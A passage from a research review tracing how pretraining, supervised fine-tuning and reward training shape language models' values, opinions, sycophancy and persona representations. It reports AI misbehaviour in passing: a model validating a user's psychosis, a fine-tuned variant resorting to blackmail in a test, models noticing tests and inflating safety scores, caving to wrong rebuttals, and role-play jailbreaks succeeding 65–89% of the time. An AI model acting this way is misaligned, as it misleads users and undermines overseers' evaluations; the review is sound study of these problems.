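The researchers describe these changes as minimal, which seems to understate them. SimPO raised support for immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. DPO's small figures also don't show that opposition to immigration and to climate action each rose 10 points as neutral answers became rarer. Still, WildChat produced a larger change than any of these.

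Preference training had limited effects here because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and seldom in stance. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result predicts this.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues used a Qwen model to write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, and in the other they swapped the labels. With supportive answers preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. With the labels swapped, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after SFT. SimPO raised support by 15 points in the first condition, and PPO changed it by two points or less in either.

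Preference training can therefore change a stance a great deal if the pairs differ clearly in that stance. The comparison between methods is less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and they saw larger shifts when they weakened it. But they also used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO or SimPO. The learning rate scales the size of each update, so this may explain some of DPO's greater effect.

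### Safety-related values in Olmo 3

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measures the values of the 7-billion-parameter conversational version of Olmo 3 throughout its training. The test uses almost 44,000 requests, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A language model rates how strongly the answer favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model converts these ratings into a score for every value.

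Values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma rose in the ranking during SFT, when the training data included examples written specifically for safety. They fell during DPO, while values the researchers class as less safe, such as luxury and sexual freedom, rose. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the study, suggests that this is because that stage rewarded only verifiable results, which have little to do with these values.

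Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. In this test, the answer that best expresses a value such as respect for intellectual property is often a refusal, so a model that refuses less will score lower on many values at once. Much of the drop in safety-related values may therefore be a single change in how readily the model complies, rather than a broad change of character. Greater compliance can still be harmful. In one case, the model had learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis.

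The labels on preference pairs can also be poor predictors of what a model will learn from them. In a separate run, the researchers applied DPO to the SFT model using comparisons meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. Even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself.

Some traits keep changing after SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares Olmo 3's checkpoints by fitting numerical parameters to their risky choices. In one set of results, the conversational model's parameters hardly changed after SFT and differed from the reasoning model's throughout. In another set, the conversational model's first parameter fell from 2.40 after SFT to 1.50 after DPO and 1.25 after reinforcement learning. SFT is plausibly the main source of the difference between the two models, as the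 study suggests, but later training clearly affected some of the choices.

### Opinions mixed in known proportions

Existing datasets differ in many ways besides the opinions they contain. Liu and colleagues therefore built their own from American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. Across these datasets, the share of examples matching one group's majority answer ranged from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They then trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

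Their main measure counts only the questions on which a model gives one group's answer or the other's. If 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer, a model that reproduced the mixture would give that answer on 70% of these questions. A model that gives it on 85% has exaggerated the imbalance by 15 points.

All five kinds of training exaggerated the imbalance of opinions in the data when the models answered reworded versions of questions covered in training. On new questions, the models leaned the same way as the data but less strongly. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities rather than only the most likely answer. They checked this because a model that gives one answer a 70% probability would choose it every time, which could produce exaggeration by itself. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though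 they still leaned towards the more common opinion.

Models whose training ended with GRPO exaggerated least, especially those trained with DPO first. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model very confident, so most of its sampled answers to a question are the same and provide little training signal for GRPO.

The same property could make GRPO poor at removing an opinion. The researchers further trained 11 Llama models that SFT had given different political leanings, from almost always Republican to almost always Democratic, on new mixtures of data. A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data made all of them neutral. DPO on balanced data left the models near their original leanings, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral. When the training included GRPO, no mixture made some of the models neutral. If a model almost never gives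 the opposing answer, GRPO can rarely reward that answer, as in Clay and colleagues' experiments with the film quotation.

Training with both DPO and GRPO worked worst, but this comparison isn't entirely fair. Liu and colleagues used the original mixture for every stage before the last, so the three-stage models had two rounds of training on the old opinions, while the two-stage models had one.

The opinion from the first stage also affected how easily a model's final opinion could be reversed. The table covers models that went through two stages and ended up leaning Democratic. It shows how often their answers switched from Democratic to Republican when the researchers either prompted them to disregard their instructions and choose the Republican answer, or scaled down the weight changes from the last stage.

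| Leaning after first SFT | Instruction to switch | Last stage scaled down |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models in the bottom row resisted the instruction but often returned to Republican answers when the researchers weakened the models' latest training. This is partly expected, because weakening the last stage brings a model closer to its earlier state. But models that had reversed their leaning also tended to switch more after additional fine-tuning on opposing answers. Two models can therefore give the same answers to a questionnaire but differ in how easily further changes to their weights would alter those answers.

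### Predicting what people do

A model could take more than values from human text. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. They collected transcripts containing nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in tasks such as choosing between gambles, recognising words and judging moral dilemmas.

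The researchers scored each model by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better: a model scores 0.51 on a choice it gave a 60% probability, and 0.69 on one it gave 50%. They then compared each base model with its post-trained versions using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores.

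Post-trained models were worse than base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Researchers commonly call even an effect of 0.2 small, but these effects were consistent across Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The gap also grew over successive generations of Qwen's instruction-following models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

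Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models had higher negative log-likelihood on people's choices than base models and also guessed those choices less accurately. Post-trained models may be too confident to capture how variable people are, which would raise their negative log-likelihood. But that can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence alone wouldn't change which response a model considered most likely. Predictions worsened most in language tasks and reasoning problems. People often make systematic errors in reasoning problems, and developers train models to avoid such errors.

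The format may have favoured the base models, because pretraining teaches models to continue transcripts. But when the researchers repeated the test in the chat format that post-trained models normally use, those models did even worse. Post-trained models may also treat a transcript as a problem to solve and give the best answer instead of the most likely human one. If so, they could still have much of the knowledge about people that they gained in pretraining, and have lost only the tendency to use it in this test.

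Further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, improved by an average of 0.28 on tasks it had not seen. The losses therefore depend on what developers train models to do after pretraining. The study doesn't separate SFT from reward training, so it can't show which contributes more.

### Imitation and its head start

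In the studies that separate the training stages, many of the largest changes in expressed values come from supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that imitating curated answers is a source of these changes distinct from both pretraining and reward.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through all the training stages, with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The two kinds of model behaved much alike in tests of refusals, harmful answers, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models, and one reader replied that Google's reward training for safety might be weak. Another reader asked how the pretrained models scored before SFT. Google DeepMind gave no such comparison, so the result doesn't show how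 much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from SFT.

SFT also comes first, and the first stage of post-training would probably cause large changes whatever method it used, because it has to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Liu and colleagues always started with SFT, so its lasting influence could come from its position as much as from imitation. Their second round of SFT is better evidence for the effect of imitation, because it could reset an opinion even when it came later.

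One way to reduce this problem is to start the later stages from a model whose values SFT has affected as little as possible. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) removed every example relevant to any of 66 values from a sample of SFT data, then fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 of the remaining examples before applying DPO. The models could learn to act as assistants with little direct training on values.

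The stages also differ in learning rate. *WildTrace* (2026) reruns the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with an SFT learning rate 80 times as high as the one for DPO or GRPO. If SFT changes a model more under such settings, the reason may be partly the larger updates rather than the use of imitation. Differences from earlier stages can also persist through later ones when the reward doesn't concern them. Ettinger and colleagues found that an advantage from DPO on a test of chat quality persisted through reinforcement learning that didn't improve scores on that test.

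The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's safety score rose after three more weeks of reward training. The extra training probably caused the increase, since Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) point out in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* that the earlier and later versions share the same base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning data. However, they also cite evidence that newer open models more often remark that someone is testing them, which inflates their safety scores, so some of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

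Finally, SFT may pass on the effects of another model's reward training. GPT-3.5, the source of WildChat's neutral answers, had been trained with RLHF. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions can spread this way. They had their post-trained Llama models answer 5,000 questions about arithmetic, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination the researchers tried, even though the questions didn't ask for opinions. The effect was largest when the teacher's training had ended with SFT followed by GRPO.

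Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* compares versions of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash that were fine-tuned on the same 10,000 Olmo SFT prompts, with answers written by different models. The version trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both habits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, depended much less on which model wrote the answers. The first two habits therefore came mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had acquired them from pretraining, imitation or reward.

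## Sycophancy as a test case

Sycophancy is the trait people most often blame on reward, usually on the grounds that raters like answers that agree with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too sycophantic. Researchers have measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several open models, so they can check whether it appears when reward training begins.

### Early findings that conflicted

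In 2022, Perez and colleagues published a test in which users state an opinion and then ask the model for its own. In one item, a researcher writes that he disagrees with people who think research on interpreting neural networks is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model thinks it is. Over many such items, a model that ignored the user's views would side with the user about half the time.

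*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier tests of sycophancy, which gave different results. Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it.

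A pretrained model could learn to agree by predicting web discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. But OpenAI's models presumably learned from such discussions too, so this doesn't explain why the results differed.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset for 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer raters had chosen. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

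The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive endorsements.

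Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including kinder feedback on arguments the user liked. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. They also pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. Reward fine-tuning can therefore be partly responsible for a disposition that began earlier in training.

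### How much raters favour agreement

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human preference data. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries.

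Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result implies that rewards fitted to these two datasets could push the same model in opposite directions on such claims.

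The researchers tested training on rewards from an AI judge, but not on these preferences. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. One rubric rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when the users were wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average when the rubrics promoted these values, and in 36.9% when they promoted the opposite. The direction was the same for all 20 values, but the effect was small considering that the rubrics were selected to produce it. Longer training might have increased the effect, since the gap was still growing when the runs ended.

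### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues applied three tests to the model families SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

- **Caving.** The model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and rebuttals push it towards a wrong answer. The score is the share of cases in which a correct answer becomes wrong.
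- **Matching opinions.** This is the test by Perez and colleagues, on which 50% is neutral.
- **Social sycophancy.** Users ask for advice, describe a conflict or make a statement with questionable assumptions. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
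|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
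| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

For preference training, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used a related method. The final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained with RLVR, while SmolLM3's final version blends the weights of two earlier versions.

In all nine rows, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

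The 92% figure understates the later stages' contribution because it includes the base model's score. Tülu 3's opinion-matching rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and DPO added 7.2 of those points. Olmo 3's rose by 21.9 points, with 8.0 from SFT, 2.2 from DPO and 11.7 from RLVR. After SFT, Olmo 3 had reached 85% of its final score but had made only 37% of the increase.

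Olmo 3's result fits the paper's title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, but it doesn't rule out reward training as a cause, because RLVR is also reward training. It is unclear why RLVR had this effect. RLVR hardly changed Olmo 3's ranking of values in the study by Sun and colleagues, and it added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3's opinion-matching. One guess is that practice on problems with a single right answer taught Olmo 3 to treat the user's biography as a clue to the expected answer.

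### What the averages hide

Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points during SFT, but its components differed. When users asked for advice, the base models already accepted their framing in over 90% of coherent replies, compared with 63% for people. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the base models validated the poster in 14–20% of coherent replies and the SFT models in 59–74%, compared with 7% for people.

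The average also leaves out the two measures on which Olmo 3 changed most during DPO. On the same forum posts, the share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%, and the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 70%.

The base models' scores are less reliable than the other models', because only 15–48% of their replies to the social test were coherent and relevant. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict on the forum posts, Olmo 3's base model sided with 99.7% of the posters and SmolLM3's with 0.2%, apparently because each repeated one label regardless of the post.

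Caving fell during SFT in all three families, but only in mathematics:

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

A model that has learned to work through a calculation can check a rebuttal by redoing the calculation, which may explain the improvement in mathematics. It could not use this method to check a medical claim supported by an invented citation.

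The overall rate is also hard to compare between stages because it covers only the questions that each version initially got right. The published rates imply that mathematics made up about a third of these questions for Tülu 3's base model and over half after SFT. With the base model's mix of subjects, the SFT version would have caved about 62% of the time, slightly more than the base model's 59%, so the apparent improvement comes from the change in mix.

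### Looking for the cause in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data made the models more likely to agree. They compared a model's internal activity when it chose the agreeing option with its activity when it chose the other. They then measured how strongly each training dataset produced the pattern associated with agreement. SFT and preference data produced it about as strongly per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each family, the four datasets that produced it most strongly all came from SFT.

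However, the pattern may not reliably indicate sycophancy. Strengthening it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic but hardly affected Olmo 3. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset contains mathematics problems, such as one about a farmer named Mr. Johnson. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words, so the measure may partly reflect tone.

The number of examples doesn't show whether preference training encouraged sycophancy either, because DPO trains on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. If the pattern does track sycophancy, preference training encouraged it.

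### How firmly a model holds an answer

A model can keep its answer after a wrong suggestion either because it gives the suggestion little weight or because it had already assigned its answer a very high probability. Yao and colleagues separated these explanations using multiple-choice questions, which let them read the probability of each option directly.

Suppose the correct answer is C and the user writes, "I think the answer is B." The *gap* is the logarithm of C's probability divided by B's, and the *push* is how much the suggestion reduces it. The answer *flips* if B becomes the most likely option. These invented figures describe two models that receive the same push:

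| | C before | B before | Gap before | Push | Gap after | C to B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.79 | −0.69 | 1 to 2 |
| Post-trained model | 96% | 2% | 3.87 | 1.79 | 2.08 | 8 to 1 |

The user's suggestion divides the odds of C against B by six in both models, but only the base model changes its answer. A test that counted only changed answers would therefore rate the post-trained model as less sycophantic, even though the suggestion influenced both models equally.

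The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its nearest rival about 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed little. Because of this larger lead, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them no less. The larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

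Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim. Every base model moved further towards an answer from a professor than towards one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, repeated on four question sets, the claim that moved the base model more also moved the released model more in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

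The evidence for that conclusion is strong on the order of the sources but weaker on the amount of deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the professor's effect, so much of that effect came from seeing the letter. In base models, the professor or the user added only about one logit to the effect of this neutral sentence, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, they added two to four logits, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. Post-training hardly changed the figure in the Llama lineage, which includes Tülu 3. Pretraining had taught all these models which sources to believe more, but much of the strength of that preference in the Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages came from post-training.

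### When the user objects

In a second experiment, the model answered a question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gave no reason and suggested no other answer. The researchers divided the questions into five groups by how firmly the model held its answer.

Three base models gave usable results. They dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in every group, except Qwen2.5 on its least firm questions. Every post-trained model dropped more than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models dropped over half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

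SFT had already taught the models to give up their answers, and later training had no consistent effect on this habit. Tülu 3 was most likely to do this after SFT, and DPO made it less likely. Olmo 2 became more likely to do it at every stage.

The released models changed their answers even more often when the user's reply named another answer. "I think the answer is B" flipped 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, but 61–100% when it came as a reply. Olmo 2 changed all its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would change its firm answers less readily than its less firm ones. The released Qwen2.5 came closer to that pattern, changing nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

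### Do the two studies agree?

Yang and colleagues found that base models give in most, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly keep their answers when a user objects. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1, so differences between the models tested can't fully explain the conflicting results.

The two studies used different objections, though. Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test named a wrong answer, and three-quarters added a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. When the user in Yao and colleagues' test named another answer, Llama's base model changed its answer about half the time, close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues measured. Half of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals also came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer. Yao and colleagues would count these as claims in the prompt, which influence every base model.

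Yang and colleagues' prompt for a second answer probably increased caving too. They gave base models a plain transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:", and a model trained to continue text is likely to write something different after that label. They tested the later checkpoints in a normal chat format without the label, so part of the fall in caving after the base stage may come from the change of prompt.

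Yao and colleagues' method may have the opposite bias. They tested base models in the chat format of their post-trained versions, and a base model might repeat its earlier letter there because repetition is common in text. They also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. The evidence that post-trained models give up their answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models don't. A better test would present the same objection to the same base models in both formats.

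The studies agree more closely about what happens after SFT. Both found that DPO reduced caving in Tülu 3 and that caving grew through the later stages of training an Olmo model, although one tested Olmo 2 and the other Olmo 3. The effect of reward training on caving seems to depend on the training recipe.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rates of inappropriate agreement also differ widely among released models, from 0.2% to 48% across the 14 they tested. The rate also depends on the information the prompt gives about the user. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised it by 7 points on average, and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini.

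### One word for several tendencies

In Yang and colleagues' results for Olmo 3, different forms of sycophancy don't rise and fall together, although they should if sycophancy were a single disposition. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points. The last two rows are based only on coherent replies.

| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caving in mathematics | −29.9 | +6.6 | +7.1 |
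| Caving in medicine | +2.6 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| Matching the user's opinion | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| Validating people who ask for advice | +37.0 | +5.2 | −0.9 |
| Accepting the framing of people who ask for advice | −3.8 | −8.5 | +0.5 |

People would call all five behaviours sycophancy, but the model acquired them at different stages. It already accepted users' framing after pretraining, and it learned most of its tendency to validate users from SFT. Over half of the increase in opinion-matching came from RLVR. Both reward stages also undid part of the resistance to mathematical rebuttals that the model had gained during SFT. An explanation that fits one of these behaviours can therefore be wrong about another in the same model.

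Even the validation that appeared during SFT may come partly from reward, because preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace the habit back that far.

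## Character representations inside the network and the persona selection model

Questionnaires and tests measure a model's outputs. Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes to produce each token, and check whether the patterns that accompany traits such as flattery or cruelty in a released model already existed in its base model. For many traits, they did. The best-known theory built on this finding is the *persona selection model*.

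### Four claims about characters

Marks and colleagues set out the theory on an Anthropic research blog in February 2026. A persona here is any character that a network has learned to simulate. As Marks and colleagues formally state it, the theory makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a probability distribution over personas. It includes hypotheses about the Assistant, the character who replies to the user and who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
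2. Post-training examples act as evidence. Training on output *y* for input *x* makes hypotheses that predict *y* more probable and hypotheses that predict the opposite less probable.
3. The result is a new distribution over Assistants, so chance and the contents of a conversation still affect which version appears.
4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determinant of how the product behaves, so one can predict the product by asking what the Assistant would do.

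The second claim applies Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of reward training to characters rather than responses, which changes the predictions. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, but evidence about a character should affect that character's replies to every prompt.

The general idea is older, and Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated it. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of characters in 2022. Shanahan and colleagues and *Conditioning Predictive Models* developed the idea in 2023, and Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025) wrote later versions. Minder and colleagues describe a view in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant might value things no developer intended.

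The theory also allows that post-training can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's software tools. It allows that the Assistant may be inconsistent from one conversation to the next, that the network can drop out of character, and that the character may not explain everything the product does. These allowances make the theory hard to refute, so the most useful evidence comes from predictions that could have failed.

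### Directions for traits

As a network processes a token, each layer outputs a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a *trait direction*, researchers have a model write many responses that show a trait and many that show its opposite, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

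The difference alone proves little, because cruel answers may also be shorter or use different words. Researchers therefore test it by *steering*. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + *c* × *μ* × *v*/|*v*|

Here *μ* is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *c* is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. If a push along the "evil" direction makes answers to neutral questions crueller, the direction can cause cruelty. This result doesn't show that it does so in ordinary use, because the network may never receive such a push.

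Chen and colleagues developed this version of the method in 2025 for finished assistants, which will act out a trait when told to. Base models don't reliably do this, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) gave the base model a description of a man named Alex who means harm and a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and let it continue the text. They used a language model to discard continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

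They did this at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 12 billion tokens. The directions may have existed earlier, when the model's text was still too garbled for the method to work. Traits differed, though, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

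The directions kept changing afterwards. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones in a space this large score close to 0. Directions from early pretraining could still steer the released model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The results mostly held for Apertus, another open model, except that evil directions taken before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

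The effects were moderate. In one set of tests on base models, steering towards evil raised the average score from about 2 to about 14 on a 100-point scale, though scores varied widely between answers.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". But users would notice the difference in volume between a model that is cruel in one reply out of a million and one that is cruel in every second reply, even though both could share the same internal direction for cruelty. In the paper's results, the largest reduction came during DPO, which weakened the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy, while SFT weakened only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. These results measure how easily steering brings out a trait, which can fall even if the trait appears just as often without steering. That may be why Yang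 and colleagues found that Olmo 3's social sycophancy rose slightly during DPO.

### Moral concepts before and after post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of direction to study five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. They built the directions from about 200 short scenarios per concern, then tested them on human-labelled Reddit posts. A post about loyalty, for example, should score higher on the loyalty direction than a comparison post.

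This held in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, so the distinctions don't depend on post-training. Some distinctions were faint, but in every combination the right post scored higher in more than 55% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers used the layer that separated the posts best, which inflates the weaker results.

Post-training changed these concepts differently in each family. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five concerns less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. After post-training, steering at the same relative strength had about 20 times as much effect as before in Mistral and three and a half times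 as much in the smaller Llama, but only a quarter to a half as much in the Qwen models. All of these models had inherited the five directions, but how much each direction affected their answers depended heavily on post-training.

Emotion representations follow a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content as accurately in the activations of base models as in those of post-trained models, although post-training changes how the network arranges that content.

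### The Assistant Axis

Directions for single traits don't show where the Assistant as a whole comes from. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost. The models answered the same 240 questions as each character, under five instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

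In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to consultants, evaluators and reviewers. The default Assistant was within 3% of the professional end of the range, while on each of the next nine directions it was at least 27% from either end. Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over the characters.

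Steering the models along the axis confirmed that it affects behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. Steering it away from the Assistant changed the answer to a claim that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical prose. Jailbreaks that assign the models a harmful role worked 65–89% of the time without steering, and less often when the models were steered towards the Assistant.

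To test whether the axis predates post-training, the researchers took it from post-trained Gemma and Llama models and added it to the matching base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. So a direction for helpful professionals existed before post-training, and its association with being an AI apparently came later.

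Lu and colleagues also report that the main directions in Gemma's base and post-trained versions are nearly identical. However, they ran the base model on answers that the post-trained version had written, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text.

Post-training holds a model only loosely in place on the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with coding or writing kept the models close to the Assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed the model about its own nature, moved them away. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Models further from the Assistant were also more likely to comply with a harmful request, but distance wasn't the only factor. A model playing an angel complied less than one playing a demon, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

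Keeping the activations from falling below the Assistant's usual level cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. If the model's good conduct depends this much on the last message, it is only partly a disposition.

### Insecure code and broad malice

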